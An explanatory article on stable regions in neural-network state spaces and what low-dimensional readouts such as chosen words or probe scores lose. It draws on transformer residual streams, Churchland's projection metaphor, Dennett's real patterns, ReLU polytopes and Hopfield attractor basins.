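# Stable regions in the state spaces of neural networks, and what low-dimensional readouts lose

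## What are a state, a region and a readout in a neural network?

A neural network is a program that computes its output by a long chain of simple arithmetic on lists of numbers. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs fit a large body of examples. At each step the network holds a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which researchers call an activation, or internal state. No one decides in advance what these numbers should mean. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 896 numbers fix a point in a space of 896 dimensions. The space of all values that the activation could take is the network's state space, or activation space.

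Hardly anyone works with the whole state. Users of a language model see the words it produces, and auditors may look at a score that summarises one aspect of the state. This raises the questions of whether the state space divides into regions within which the network behaves in much the same way, and what is lost when something much smaller than the state represents it. Both questions belong to interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute by examining their internals. They apply to any neural network, but the terms are easiest to understand in language models.

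### One sentence through a transformer

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the unfinished sentence "The house at the end of the street was very" as an example. One of the models tested is Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba with about half a billion weights. Like nearly all language models, it is a transformer, a network that processes text in a stack of similar layers.

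The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Janiak and colleagues give the vocabulary size as 151,936. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, count 151,646 actual tokens; the other 290 entries are padding that suits training on many processors. A table supplies a vector, an ordered list of 896 numbers, for each token. If every word in the example is one token, the sentence becomes ten vectors, one at each position.

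These vectors then pass through 24 layers, each with an attention block and a feedforward block. The attention block moves information between positions. For the position of "very", it computes how much to take from each of the ten positions, including "very" itself, and adds the resulting mixture to the vector there, which then depends on "house" and "street". Qwen2-0.5B does this with 14 attention heads in parallel, each working in 64 dimensions. The feedforward block processes each position separately. It expands the 896 numbers to 4,864, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 896.

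Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If x₀ is the vector from the table, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention and feedforward blocks of layer k add, then after the last layer

x₂₄ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₂₄ + m₂₄).

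The stream carries what each layer adds but does no computation itself. Later layers can use anything added earlier, unless a layer in between has subtracted it.

Only the final vector at the last position determines the next word. Attention can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains. After a last rescaling, the network multiplies this vector by a large matrix with one column for each vocabulary item. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives the formula for a single word w: its score, or logit, is x · u_w, the sum of the products of the state's numbers with those in the word's own column. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities,

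p(w) = exp(logit of w) / sum of exp(logit of v) over all items v,

so that a lead of one point in logit makes a word about 2.7 times as likely as its rival. The program then takes the most probable word or, more often in everyday use, draws one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. For the example sentence the top prediction is "quiet". The program appends the chosen word and runs the network again for the next one.

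On the second run, the network can draw on what it has already stored, which is two short vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, treat this cache as the hidden state that carries a transformer's history. In Qwen2-0.5B it holds 6,144 numbers per token, calculated from the dimensions that Yang and colleagues list. An activation at one layer and one position is therefore only part of what the network holds, and any claim about "the state" needs to specify which part.

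Larger models have wider states. Qwen2's 72-billion-weight version has 8,192 dimensions but the same vocabulary of actual tokens as the smaller versions. Newer designs also change the stream itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 61 layers and 7,168 dimensions whose residual stream has four parallel vectors, or 28,672 numbers, at each position. In Kimi K3, which has 93 layers and the same width, a learned mixture of at most nine earlier vectors partly replaces the plain sum, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). In Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which catalogues open models up to late November 2026, attention and feedforward blocks remain the common pattern, but GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to several. The definitions that follow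 are written with Qwen2's plain stream in mind.

### Distance and direction

Calling the activation a point requires no assumptions about the network. Distance and direction are additional structure, and showing that they mean anything for the network requires an argument.

The argument for comparing activations by distance is that the logits depend continuously on the activation, so a small enough change to an activation changes the logits only a little, and activations that are very close together produce similar behaviour. But how small the change must be may vary greatly across the state space, and continuity alone gives no useful bound.

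Direction has an exact meaning at the very end of the network. From the two formulas above,

log( p(quiet) / p(loud) ) = x · (u_quiet − u_loud),

so moving the final state along the direction u_quiet − u_loud raises the odds of "quiet" over "loud" by a factor that anyone can calculate beforehand. Movement at right angles to that direction leaves these odds alone. In the middle of the network nothing guarantees this. A vector added at layer 5 changes the input to every later block, and those blocks do not respond in proportion. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this point against a common inference: that layers add their outputs does not show that adding a vector will have a simple effect further on.

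Experience supports the use of directions there. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) give the classic example from early work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". A state would then be a sum of such steps. For example, *How to track your tangent space* (2026) suggests "Paris" as the sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with no contribution from "baseball". Lee and colleagues point out that the theoretical derivations they examine cover only the last layer.

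Ordinary distance between states is also only a convenient convention, because the network's predictions do not determine it. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing what the model does. Rotation preserves distances, but *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a broader freedom at the output, where any invertible change of coordinates leaves the predictions unchanged if the word columns change to match. For example, if one multiplies a single coordinate of every final state by ten and divides the matching entry of every word column by ten, all the logits and probabilities stay the same, but states that differ in that coordinate are now ten times as far apart along it.

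Janiak and colleagues note that a transformer's normalisation steps, which rescale vectors to a standard size, leave its activations close to the surface of a sphere in the high-dimensional space. But an experimenter can write any 896 numbers into the network, including ones that no text would produce. Activations that come from real text are called natural activations, and findings about them may not hold for invented ones.

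### Regions, and what makes one stable

In the loosest sense, a region is a set of states that share some stated feature of the network's behaviour. For example, the final states x for which "quiet" has the highest logit are those where x · (u_quiet − u_w) is positive for every other word w. They form a wedge with flat sides. Any network that picks the top item from a list, trained or not, divides its final state space into such wedges. Within the wedge, the probability of "quiet" can vary from a narrow lead to near certainty. Regions of this kind therefore exist whether the network's output probabilities change gradually across the state space or stay nearly constant over large areas with sharp changes between them.

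A stable region is a part of the state space within which small changes to the activation barely change the output, while at its boundary small changes have large effects. To make this precise, Janiak and colleagues run the network on a prompt p, replace the activation after the first layer at the last position with a vector X they choose, and let the remaining layers run as usual. F_p(X) is the last layer's output vector. If stable regions exist, F_p(X) changes slowly as X moves within one and quickly as X crosses into another. On a graph of output change against activation change, the slow part appears as a flat stretch, called an activation plateau.

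The rest of the prompt stays fixed during the substitution, so a region is specific to a layer, position and context, and the same X could fall in a different region after a different opening. The definition doesn't specify how little change counts as "barely", so whether stable regions exist is a matter of degree. A network could have steep boundaries, gentle ones, or slopes so even that there is no point in talking about boundaries. Stable regions are different from the flat-sided polytopes on which some networks are exactly linear, and from the basins from which a system moves towards an attractor, which are other ways that mathematicians and physicists divide spaces.

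### Readouts

A readout is any quantity that someone computes from the internal state and uses to stand for it. Three are in common use.

The chosen word is the smallest readout in everyday use. Picking one of 151,646 tokens conveys at most 17.2 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The state's 896 numbers take up 14,336 bits, at 16 bits each. Zhu and colleagues make the same comparison for a state of 2,560 numbers and get about 15 bits against 40,960. These ratios can mislead because they compare storage space. The state after "very" is computed from ten tokens by fixed arithmetic, and about 172 bits are enough to number every possible ten-token prompt, so much of the 14,336 bits must be empty or redundant in this case. The word still conveys far less than the state could hold about the prompt.

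The network computes a new state for every word it chooses, so a sentence is a readout of a series of states. People also ask models to describe their own reasoning and treat the answers as a readout of the earlier states. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) claims that whatever the hidden state represented beyond the chosen word, such as several plausible next steps, disappears at decoding. This is right for someone reading the text, apart from what later words may reveal, but too strong for the network. The network discards the final vector, but the keys and values cached at that position remain available to every later position, which can therefore still use much of the computation that led to the vector.

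A probe score comes from a small model that researchers train to detect some property in the activations, such as whether a film review is favourable. The usual probe is linear and computes a single number, w · x + b, where w is a direction learned from labelled examples and b is a constant. Two states that differ only in the 895 dimensions at right angles to w receive the same score. A probe can detect a property that the network never uses, so its score, unlike a word, may have nothing to do with the output.

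If a network's behaviour depends only on which region its state is in, a readout is adequate when it never gives the same value to states from different regions. It does not need to recover the exact state. Ten bits are enough to identify one of a thousand regions, so a very small readout could in principle preserve everything that matters for behaviour. If behaviour instead varies smoothly across the state space, any coarse readout loses some information about it, though the loss may be small.

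A large readout can also fail this test. Suppose a chat model is about to refuse one request and comply with another, and its first word is "I" in both cases. That word does not distinguish the two states, however far apart they are. This counts as a failure if the behaviour in question is the whole reply, but not if it is only the next word. F_p measures the output at one position, so a region that is stable by that measure could still contain states that lead to different replies.

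### Three claims about loss

"The readout loses information" can mean several things, and people often run them together.

Losing information in a readout can mean that the information is destroyed. Two different states give the same readout, so nobody who has only the readout can tell which state produced it, whatever their skill or computing power. This loss is a property of the map from states to readouts. The state is unchanged, and someone with access to the network can take a different readout.

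Or it can mean that the information is present but hard to extract. Suppose a property holds exactly when one of two coordinates is positive and the other is negative. If the states are spread evenly over the four sign combinations, no linear probe on those two coordinates can read the property reliably, but multiplying the coordinates and checking the sign of the product gives the right answer every time. The information that an observer with limited means can extract is called usable information, and it can be much less than the information present.

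The remaining claim, that what the readout leaves out matters for predicting behaviour, does not follow from either of the others. A chosen word preserves almost no information about where in a stable region the state lay, but if the region really is flat, that loss makes almost no difference to the next word. However, a property that a linear probe misses may remain in the activation and determine how the next paragraph goes.

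The claims also call for different evidence. Finding two states that a readout maps to the same value is enough to show that it destroys information. Showing that information is present but hard to extract requires a stronger method that succeeds where a weaker one failed. To test whether the missing part affects the network's response, researchers have to change that part of the state while holding the readout fixed and see whether the behaviour changes, or at least check whether knowing that part improves predictions of what the network does next.

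## Where does the idea come from that a sentence is a projection of a richer state?

The comparison of sentences to projections predates language models and comes from a dispute about whether beliefs exist. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1981) argued that they may not. People ordinarily explain each other's actions by beliefs, desires and similar states whose content a sentence can express, as in "she believes that the train is late". Philosophers call this everyday theory folk psychology. Churchland thought it was quite probably false and expected neuroscience to replace it, as chemistry replaced alchemy.

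Churchland sketched three possible futures to make the replacement imaginable. In one of them, neuroscientists discover that a person's cognitive state is a set of figurative "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions. Laws govern how the solids move, interact and change shape. Nobody can specify the solids exactly, but approximations predict behaviour very well in the short term. A sentence that the person would confidently assert is "merely a one-dimensional projection" of one of these solids, cast by the brain's language areas onto the surface of the speaker's language. Churchland compared this to the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave.

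He concedes that such sentences "carry significant information" about the state, which is why people can use them to communicate. But a projection reflects only a narrow part of its original, so he concludes that sentences cannot represent everything that governs how the state changes, or even everything that bears on whether a person is thinking well.

The geometry shows that a projection loses information, but not that the lost information matters for predicting behaviour. A ball and a can may cast the same round shadow, so you can't identify the object from its shadow alone, but the shadow is enough to judge whether the object will fit through a round hole. In Churchland's story the missing dimensions matter because he stipulates that the true laws are about the solids.

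Calling a sentence "one-dimensional" also doesn't explain why it loses information. A row of digits is one-dimensional, but a long enough row can specify a point in five dimensions to any desired precision. The limit must therefore come from what ordinary sentences describe and how short they are. Churchland's next scenario fits this reading, since in it people construct a new spoken language that follows the brain's activity more closely and makes communication about ten times as efficient.

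Churchland's well-known numbers belong to the remaining scenario, in which implants connect people's brains directly. He models the connection on the corpus callosum, a cable of about 200 million nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. If each fibre can take one of only two states each second, the cable's capacity is over 2 × 10⁸ bits a second. He puts spoken English at under 500 bits a second, about 400,000 times less. Like the storage figures for a language model's state, these are capacities, and a poor guide to what behaviour requires. Churchland mentions that people born without a corpus callosum show little or no behavioural deficit, apparently because their hemispheres learn to use less direct pathways.

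He calls all three scenarios speculations and asks readers to indulge their "lack of actual substance". The projection passage describes one way the mind could work, and he offers no measurements to support it.

### Concepts as regions

Artificial neural networks gave Churchland an actual state space to work with. He developed the resulting view from about 1986 until his book *Plato's Camera* (2012). Matthew Brown, a philosopher who wrote his dissertation under Churchland, summarises it in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, a 2026 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

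These networks have a layer of hidden units between input and output. Every input produces a point in this layer's state space, which has one dimension for each hidden unit. Training moves these points until inputs that are similar in ways that matter for the task lie close together. Churchland regards the result as a map of similarities and differences, in which a concept is a dense region and thinking is transforming one point into another. A noisy or incomplete input can still lead to the right output, which he calls vector completion.

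Brown's example is a network that learns to classify faces as male or female. Its activation space develops a region for each, with typical faces as the main attractors, exaggerated ones at the extremes and ambiguous ones near the border. The word "female" identifies the region but not the position within it, so a listener can't tell whether the face is typical or borderline. This applies the old idea of projection to points and regions instead of solids, in a form researchers can check.

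Early evidence of such maps came from NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to pronounce written English. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) recount in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that when the two researchers grouped its hidden activations by closeness, hard "c" landed in the same group as "k", and the broadest division was between consonants and vowels.

But a dense region is only a place where many activations fall. Clusters like NETtalk's do not show that such a region is also stable or an attractor.

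### Does a distributed network have beliefs?

If a network's knowledge is a map, it may contain nothing that corresponds to a single belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue this for networks that spread each piece of information over many connections. By a belief they mean a separate state with a definite content, which can cause an inference while other beliefs play no part in it. Suppose a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau may infer that he is lying from the belief that the hotel is closed, from the belief that the train no longer runs, or from both. People ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which of these beliefs caused his inference.

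Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge ten true and six false sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". The trained network also judged two new sentences correctly, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". Each answer drew on many weights, and each weight helped to store many sentences. They argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular sentence caused an answer. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the original's in many places, and they found no part that stood for the added sentence. However, two separately trained networks might differ widely even without an extra sentence, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

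Churchland's map suggests that the network's belief that dogs have fur could instead be the point it reaches when it processes "Dogs have fur", with its four hidden units at 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a person goes on believing that kangaroos are marsupials for years without thinking about it, whereas the network is at a given point only while it processes the matching sentence. They say a lasting disposition to reach the point can't be the belief either, because it depends on the same weights as all the other dispositions and can't act separately from them.

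They conclude only that if such networks are the right account of human memory, there are no beliefs. They also concede that discovering a hidden, separable code would seriously undermine the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Forster and Saidel argued in 1994 that sophisticated analysis can pick out which stored information was causally relevant. Under the linear representation hypothesis, language models have a separable code, though for concepts and not whole beliefs. Results from a network with four hidden units can't establish whether larger networks have such a code.

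### Comparing two state spaces

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different difficulty in 1992. If a concept is a position in a space, then two people share it only if they have matching positions in the same space. But two networks may have different numbers of units, and so spaces of different dimensions. Even if the numbers are equal, the third unit in one network might not represent the same property as the third unit in the other. We could match the dimensions only if we already knew which ones stood for the same properties, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning.

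Laakso and Cottrell answered that the dimensions don't need to match. One can give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. The correlation is high if the same pairs of inputs are close together or far apart in both networks, however many units each has. Shifting, rotating or uniformly enlarging one of the spaces doesn't change the correlation.

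They tested this on networks that learned to name 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. To imitate species with different sense organs, they encoded the measured light as decimals, as binary digits or as graded bumps of activity. A fourth encoding gave only each sample's position in the list, which carried some information because the list was sorted by colour. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different random weights.

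The correlations all exceeded 0.87 among networks with the same encoding, and 0.8 across the three encodings of light. Part of this agreement comes from the inputs, since the decimal and graded encodings were already almost perfectly correlated, and the binary encoding correlated with both at about 0.6. The list-number encoding was almost unrelated to the others at the input and gave somewhat lower correlations in the hidden layer.

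In another experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten agreed closely, at 0.934 on average, when their inputs were encoded the same way. Their hidden activations correlated only weakly with the inputs, so the networks were not just copying them. But agreement was only about 0.3 between networks trained on measured light and networks trained on list numbers. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training is the likely cause, but they did not test this. The result is a good answer to the worry about different numbers of units, but a weaker one for minds whose inputs have little in common.

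Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that it answers a different question. Laakso and Cottrell's dimensions are units in a network, while the dimensions of a concept are properties such as hardness or weight. Similar activations need not mean similar things. Suppose two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks that rocks are livelier than turtles. Their agreement does not show that they have the same concept of a rock.

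This is a serious objection to a theory of meaning, but a less serious one to the search for regions, because researchers can test whether two networks group inputs the same way without deciding what either network represents. Neuroscientists do something similar when they compare brains with computer models, and *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) starts from the same problem of matching the units of one system to those of another. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that the similarity scores can lead to incorrect inferences about mechanism. Rotation does not affect the correlation, but stretching along a single axis does, so two versions of a language model that make identical predictions but differ in the scale of one coordinate could appear dissimilar.

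### What a coarse description can predict

Folk psychology works well in daily life, and many philosophers take this as evidence that it is roughly true. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes the argument precise. He considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots, which show black bars with random errors added. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, stating the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits, since each exception takes about ten bits to locate. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

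Often the exceptions don't matter, and "bars with 25 per cent noise" is enough. That phrase fits a vast number of pictures, so it loses information about which one the sender had, but it keeps what the receiver wanted. Dennett thinks talk of beliefs and desires works the same way. It picks out a pattern in behaviour that allows prediction, without requiring a separate structure in the brain for each belief. For example, he estimates that treating a chess opponent as someone who wants to win usually rules out about ninety per cent of the legal moves. If there are thirty, the player can narrow them to about three but can't tell which of those to expect.

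In a related argument against Ramsey and colleagues, *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that nobody concludes tables and chairs don't exist just because they aren't among the basic objects of quantum physics.

Churchland's side answers that a false theory can succeed in practice, as it did for alchemists, and that people tend to overlook the failures of a theory they have always used. Churchland lists many things that folk psychology doesn't explain, including sleep, mental illness, learning and the ability to catch a ball on the run. These gaps are real, but they are compatible with Dennett's view, since a description can predict what someone will buy and be useless for explaining how that person catches a ball. Dennett's argument shows that a readout can lose most of the state and still allow good predictions, but it doesn't show that sentences are such a readout for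 every kind of behaviour.

### The case for applying Churchland to language models

Brown argues that anyone trying to understand language models should start with Churchland, because Churchland worked out his account for artificial networks. The account may apply to these networks even if they are poor models of the brain. If Churchland is right, reasoning is the transformation of activations in a space that maps the subject matter. The common objection that language models don't reason, because reasoning consists of orderly steps in something like sentences, would then assume the folk psychology that he rejected.

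Churchland wrote about older and much smaller networks, so the account may not apply to transformers. Brown replies that transformers still consist of layers of units with weighted connections, and that the technical advances mostly don't matter philosophically. But one difference does matter for regions. A transformer also draws on its cache of earlier tokens, so a single point on a single map does not determine what it will do.

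Brown also notes that Churchland's networks mostly took in images or sounds, while language models learn about the world through text. This difference affects the projection argument more than he allows. Churchland expected sentences to be poor guides to thought partly because he saw language as "an extremely peripheral activity", a late skill of brains that evolved for other work. Language models acquire most of their abilities by predicting text, so this reason does not apply to them. Their sentences may still omit much of the internal state, but researchers can record and alter that state, which nobody could do with the solids Churchland described in 1981.

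## In what senses can a state space divide into regions?

Brown calls typical faces "attractors" in the activation space of a face classifier. The word fits only loosely, because an image passes through such a network once and no state moves towards anything over time. Mathematicians have two exact ways of dividing a state space. One groups the states on which a network computes the same linear formula, and each group is a polytope. The other applies to networks that repeat the same step, and groups the starting states that end up in the same place into a basin of attraction.

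### Pieces on which a network is linear

Polytopes come from a component called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, w · x + b, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs for which w · x + b is zero form a flat boundary between those where the unit is "off" (outputs zero) and those where it is "on". This boundary is a line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more.

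Three ReLUs with two inputs draw three lines across a plane. If no two lines are parallel and the three do not meet in one point, they cut the plane into seven pieces, a triangle and six unbounded pieces around it. Three units have 2³ = 8 patterns of on and off, but one of these never occurs, because no point lies on the required side of all three lines. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use a general formula that Zaslavsky proved in 1975. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes make at most

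C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

pieces, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For three lines in a plane this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. If there are no more hyperplanes than dimensions, the sum equals 2ⁿ, so every pattern can occur.

Within one piece, the layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Later layers cut the pieces further. A later unit's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, because the formula that feeds the later unit changes there. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the inputs sharing one on-off pattern form a convex set, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. If two states lie in the same piece, the network's output for their average is therefore exactly the average of their outputs.

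A polytope isn't necessarily stable. If the next layer multiplies a single ReLU's output by 1,000, the resulting function has only two linear pieces, but on one of them the output rises by 1,000 for every unit of input. At the boundary between polytopes, the output's slope changes but the output doesn't jump. A wide region where the output barely changes can also contain thousands of polytopes, each with a nearly constant formula.

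### Counting the polytopes

Montúfar and colleagues explain how depth can multiply the number of pieces by folding the input space. A layer that computes the absolute value of two coordinates, using two ReLUs for each, maps all four quadrants of the plane onto one. Any line that a later layer adds there appears four times in the original plane, and another fold multiplies the copies again. With suitable weights, their construction gives a network with two inputs and three layers of eight units at least 9,472 pieces, whereas a single layer of 24 units can have at most 301. For layers of a fixed width, the guaranteed number of pieces grows exponentially with depth.

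But that is the number for weights chosen to produce many pieces. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) take a known construction that makes a sawtooth curve with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 units, so 34 units make 1,024 teeth. When they added modest random noise to its weights and constants, most of the teeth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that a sufficiently small disturbance of the weights cannot reduce the count. Both statements are correct, but the disturbance may have to be very small, and training is unlikely to find weights that produce so many pieces by accident.

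Hanin and Rolnick then counted the pieces in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. Along a straight line through the input space, the number of pieces stayed close to the number of units in the network, whatever its depth, though it dipped early in training before recovering. In a two-dimensional slice, the number of pieces was about half the square of the number of units, or some 1,800 for a network with 60 units. Training on random data, which should favour complicated functions, made little difference.

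These numbers are small only compared with the exponential maximum. For 60 units and 784 inputs, the limit from Hanin and Rolnick's theorem is no lower than the number of possible on-off patterns, 2⁶⁰ or about 10¹⁸. That limit would allow every image in any dataset to have its own polytope. The polytopes are also thin. In a network with n units, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, so it shrinks as networks grow.

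The state space of a language model divides into polytopes only approximately, at best. Attention multiplies activations by one another, which is not linear, and most recent models use smooth functions in place of ReLUs. In the feedforward block, numbers called gates still act somewhat like a ReLU's switch, scaling other numbers up or down. Janiak and colleagues moved an activation in Qwen2-0.5B in a straight line from one prompt's state to another's. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign along the way, but the output suggested that the activation crossed only one boundary between stable regions. If language models have stable regions, each one probably covers a great many polytopes.

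### The polytope lens

Groups of polytopes may be more useful than single ones. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose describing networks by such groups because they found the usual units, neurons and directions, unsatisfactory. A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, and one in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A direction in activation space more often has a single meaning, but that meaning should stay the same when the activation is scaled up, and sometimes it changes. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activation for a picture of a cougar, the classifier changed its answer to cheetah.

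Black and colleagues label each polytope with a spline code, a list of ones and zeros that records which units are on. The codes of two polytopes that share a boundary differ in only one digit, so their linear formulas differ little unless the unit that switches has unusually large weights. The number of digits in which two codes differ is therefore a rough measure of how differently the network processes the two states. They suggest that a feature, the basic unit of meaning in a network, is a group of nearby polytopes with similar formulas.

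This is a good reason to group neighbours, but it doesn't determine where a group should end, because small differences add up over a long chain of neighbours. Groups would have natural edges only if boundaries were denser in some places than in others.

Black and colleagues looked for such crowding of boundaries in InceptionV1. The trained network had more boundaries per unit of distance between the activations of two images from different classes than between those of two images from the same class. An untrained network did not show this difference. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and it grew towards the output. They also expected boundaries to be dense wherever scaling an activation changes the predicted class, but the results were mixed. The density peaked about halfway between the activation and zero, even for random directions, and many class changes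 at large scales happened where boundaries were sparse.

They also sorted activations from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, by spline code alone. Most of the resulting clusters had one recognisable meaning. For example, one contained "http" and "https", and another contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. This is weaker support than it seems, because any fairly smooth function treats nearby points alike. Most of the directions they extracted from the same model also had a single meaning.

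A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens* objected that every ReLU network, even one with random weights, has polytopes, so their existence cannot show what a network has learned. The comparison with an untrained network partly answers this, because the extra boundaries between classes appeared only after training. Sharkey points out that directions and polytopes can both be meaningful. If all the boundaries pass through zero, each polytope extends outwards without limit, so knowing which polytope a state is in gives its rough direction. Black and colleagues say they are not sure the gains justify giving up directions that mean the same thing everywhere.

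### Basins in a network of four units

A basin of attraction depends on how states change over time. Suppose a network applies the same rule repeatedly, so that each state determines the next. A state that the rule leaves unchanged is a fixed point. If nearby states also move towards it, it is an attractor, and the set of all starting states that end up there is its basin. Attractors can also be cycles or more complicated sets.

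The classic example is the network that John Hopfield described in 1982 as a model of memory. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes* calls it a key link between neural networks and the physics of disordered magnets. Each unit has the value 1 or −1 and is connected to every other unit. To store a pattern, one makes the connections positive between units with the same value in the pattern and negative between units with different values.

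A small example has four units and the pattern p = (1, 1, −1, −1). The weight between units i and j is pᵢ × pⱼ, and no unit connects to itself. The units update one at a time. Each unit multiplies the values of the other three by the connecting weights, adds the results, and takes the sign of the total as its new value. The total is never zero because it is the sum of three terms, each 1 or −1.

Now start the network at (1, −1, −1, −1), which is p with an error in unit 2. The total for unit 2 is

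(1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (−1 × −1) = 3,

so unit 2 changes to 1. The totals for units 1, 3 and 4 are 1, −1 and −1, which match the values they already have. Whatever the order of updating, the network returns to p and stays there. The mirror image (−1, −1, 1, 1) is a fixed point as well, although nobody stored it, because only agreement between units enters the rule.

Hopfield defined the energy of a state as E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, summed over all ordered pairs of units. No update raises the energy. The 16 states sort as follows.

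| Units that match p | Number of states | Energy | Where the network settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −6 | p |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | p |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | p or the mirror image |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | the mirror image |
| 0 | 1 | −6 | the mirror image |

Five states fall to p and five to its mirror image. The other six lie on a ridge between the two valleys, where whichever unit is updated first changes sign. The network ends at p if that unit disagreed with p, and at the mirror image if it agreed. If all four units were updated at once, a network on the ridge would alternate forever between a state and its opposite. The review *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes a Hopfield network as moving towards the basin of the closest attractor, but on the ridge both attractors are equally close. The basins therefore depend on the order of updating as well as the weights.

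The example also shows what a small readout can miss. Suppose an observer sees only unit 1 at the start, and guesses that the network will settle into p if the unit is 1 and into the mirror image if it is −1. Among the ten states whose destination doesn't depend on the update order, the guess is wrong for two, the state in each basin that has its error in unit 1. Once the network has settled, the same guess is always right. Reading two units at the start doesn't solve the problem, because if one matches p and the other matches the mirror image, the state could be in either basin. But a single number is enough if it combines all four units. The sum p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ is positive throughout p's basin and negative throughout the other, so a linear probe that computes it classifies all ten states correctly.

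The network removes the differences between states in the same basin. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, describe this process both as telling signal from noise and as moving downhill on an energy landscape. After the network has settled, its state no longer contains information about which of the five starting states it came from, so even a readout of the full state could not recover it.

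### Attractors that networks learn

Hopfield chose his weights by a rule, so he knew where the attractors would be. A recurrent network reads a sequence item by item and applies the same weights at every step. When training sets those weights, researchers have to search for the attractors afterwards. David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a way to do this in 2013. They hold the input constant, measure how fast the state moves, and adjust the state until the speed is zero or close to it. They repeat this from many starting states to find the fixed points. Near each one, they replace the network with a linear approximation, which shows whether small displacements shrink or grow.

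One of their test networks had to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three input channels was positive or negative. That makes 2³ = 8 possible memories, and the search found eight stable fixed points. Between them were saddle points, which attract states from some directions and push them away along others. This network's state space divides into discrete basins because the task requires eight discrete memories.

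Other tasks need memories that vary continuously. For example, a rule that replaces each of two numbers with their average turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), which then stays the same. Every pair of equal numbers is a fixed point, and these points form a line. If a disturbance makes the numbers unequal, the next step removes the difference between them, but if it raises both by 0.1, the change is permanent. Neuroscientists call such a set of fixed points a continuous attractor. If the remembered quantity is an angle, such as the direction an animal's head is pointing, the fixed points form a ring.

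A line or ring of fixed points is stable as a whole, but it does not divide into regions. A readout with only a few values, such as "left" and "right", loses information that the network preserves. An experimenter who disturbs the state only at right angles to the line will always see it recover, and could wrongly conclude that the network has a single stable state there.

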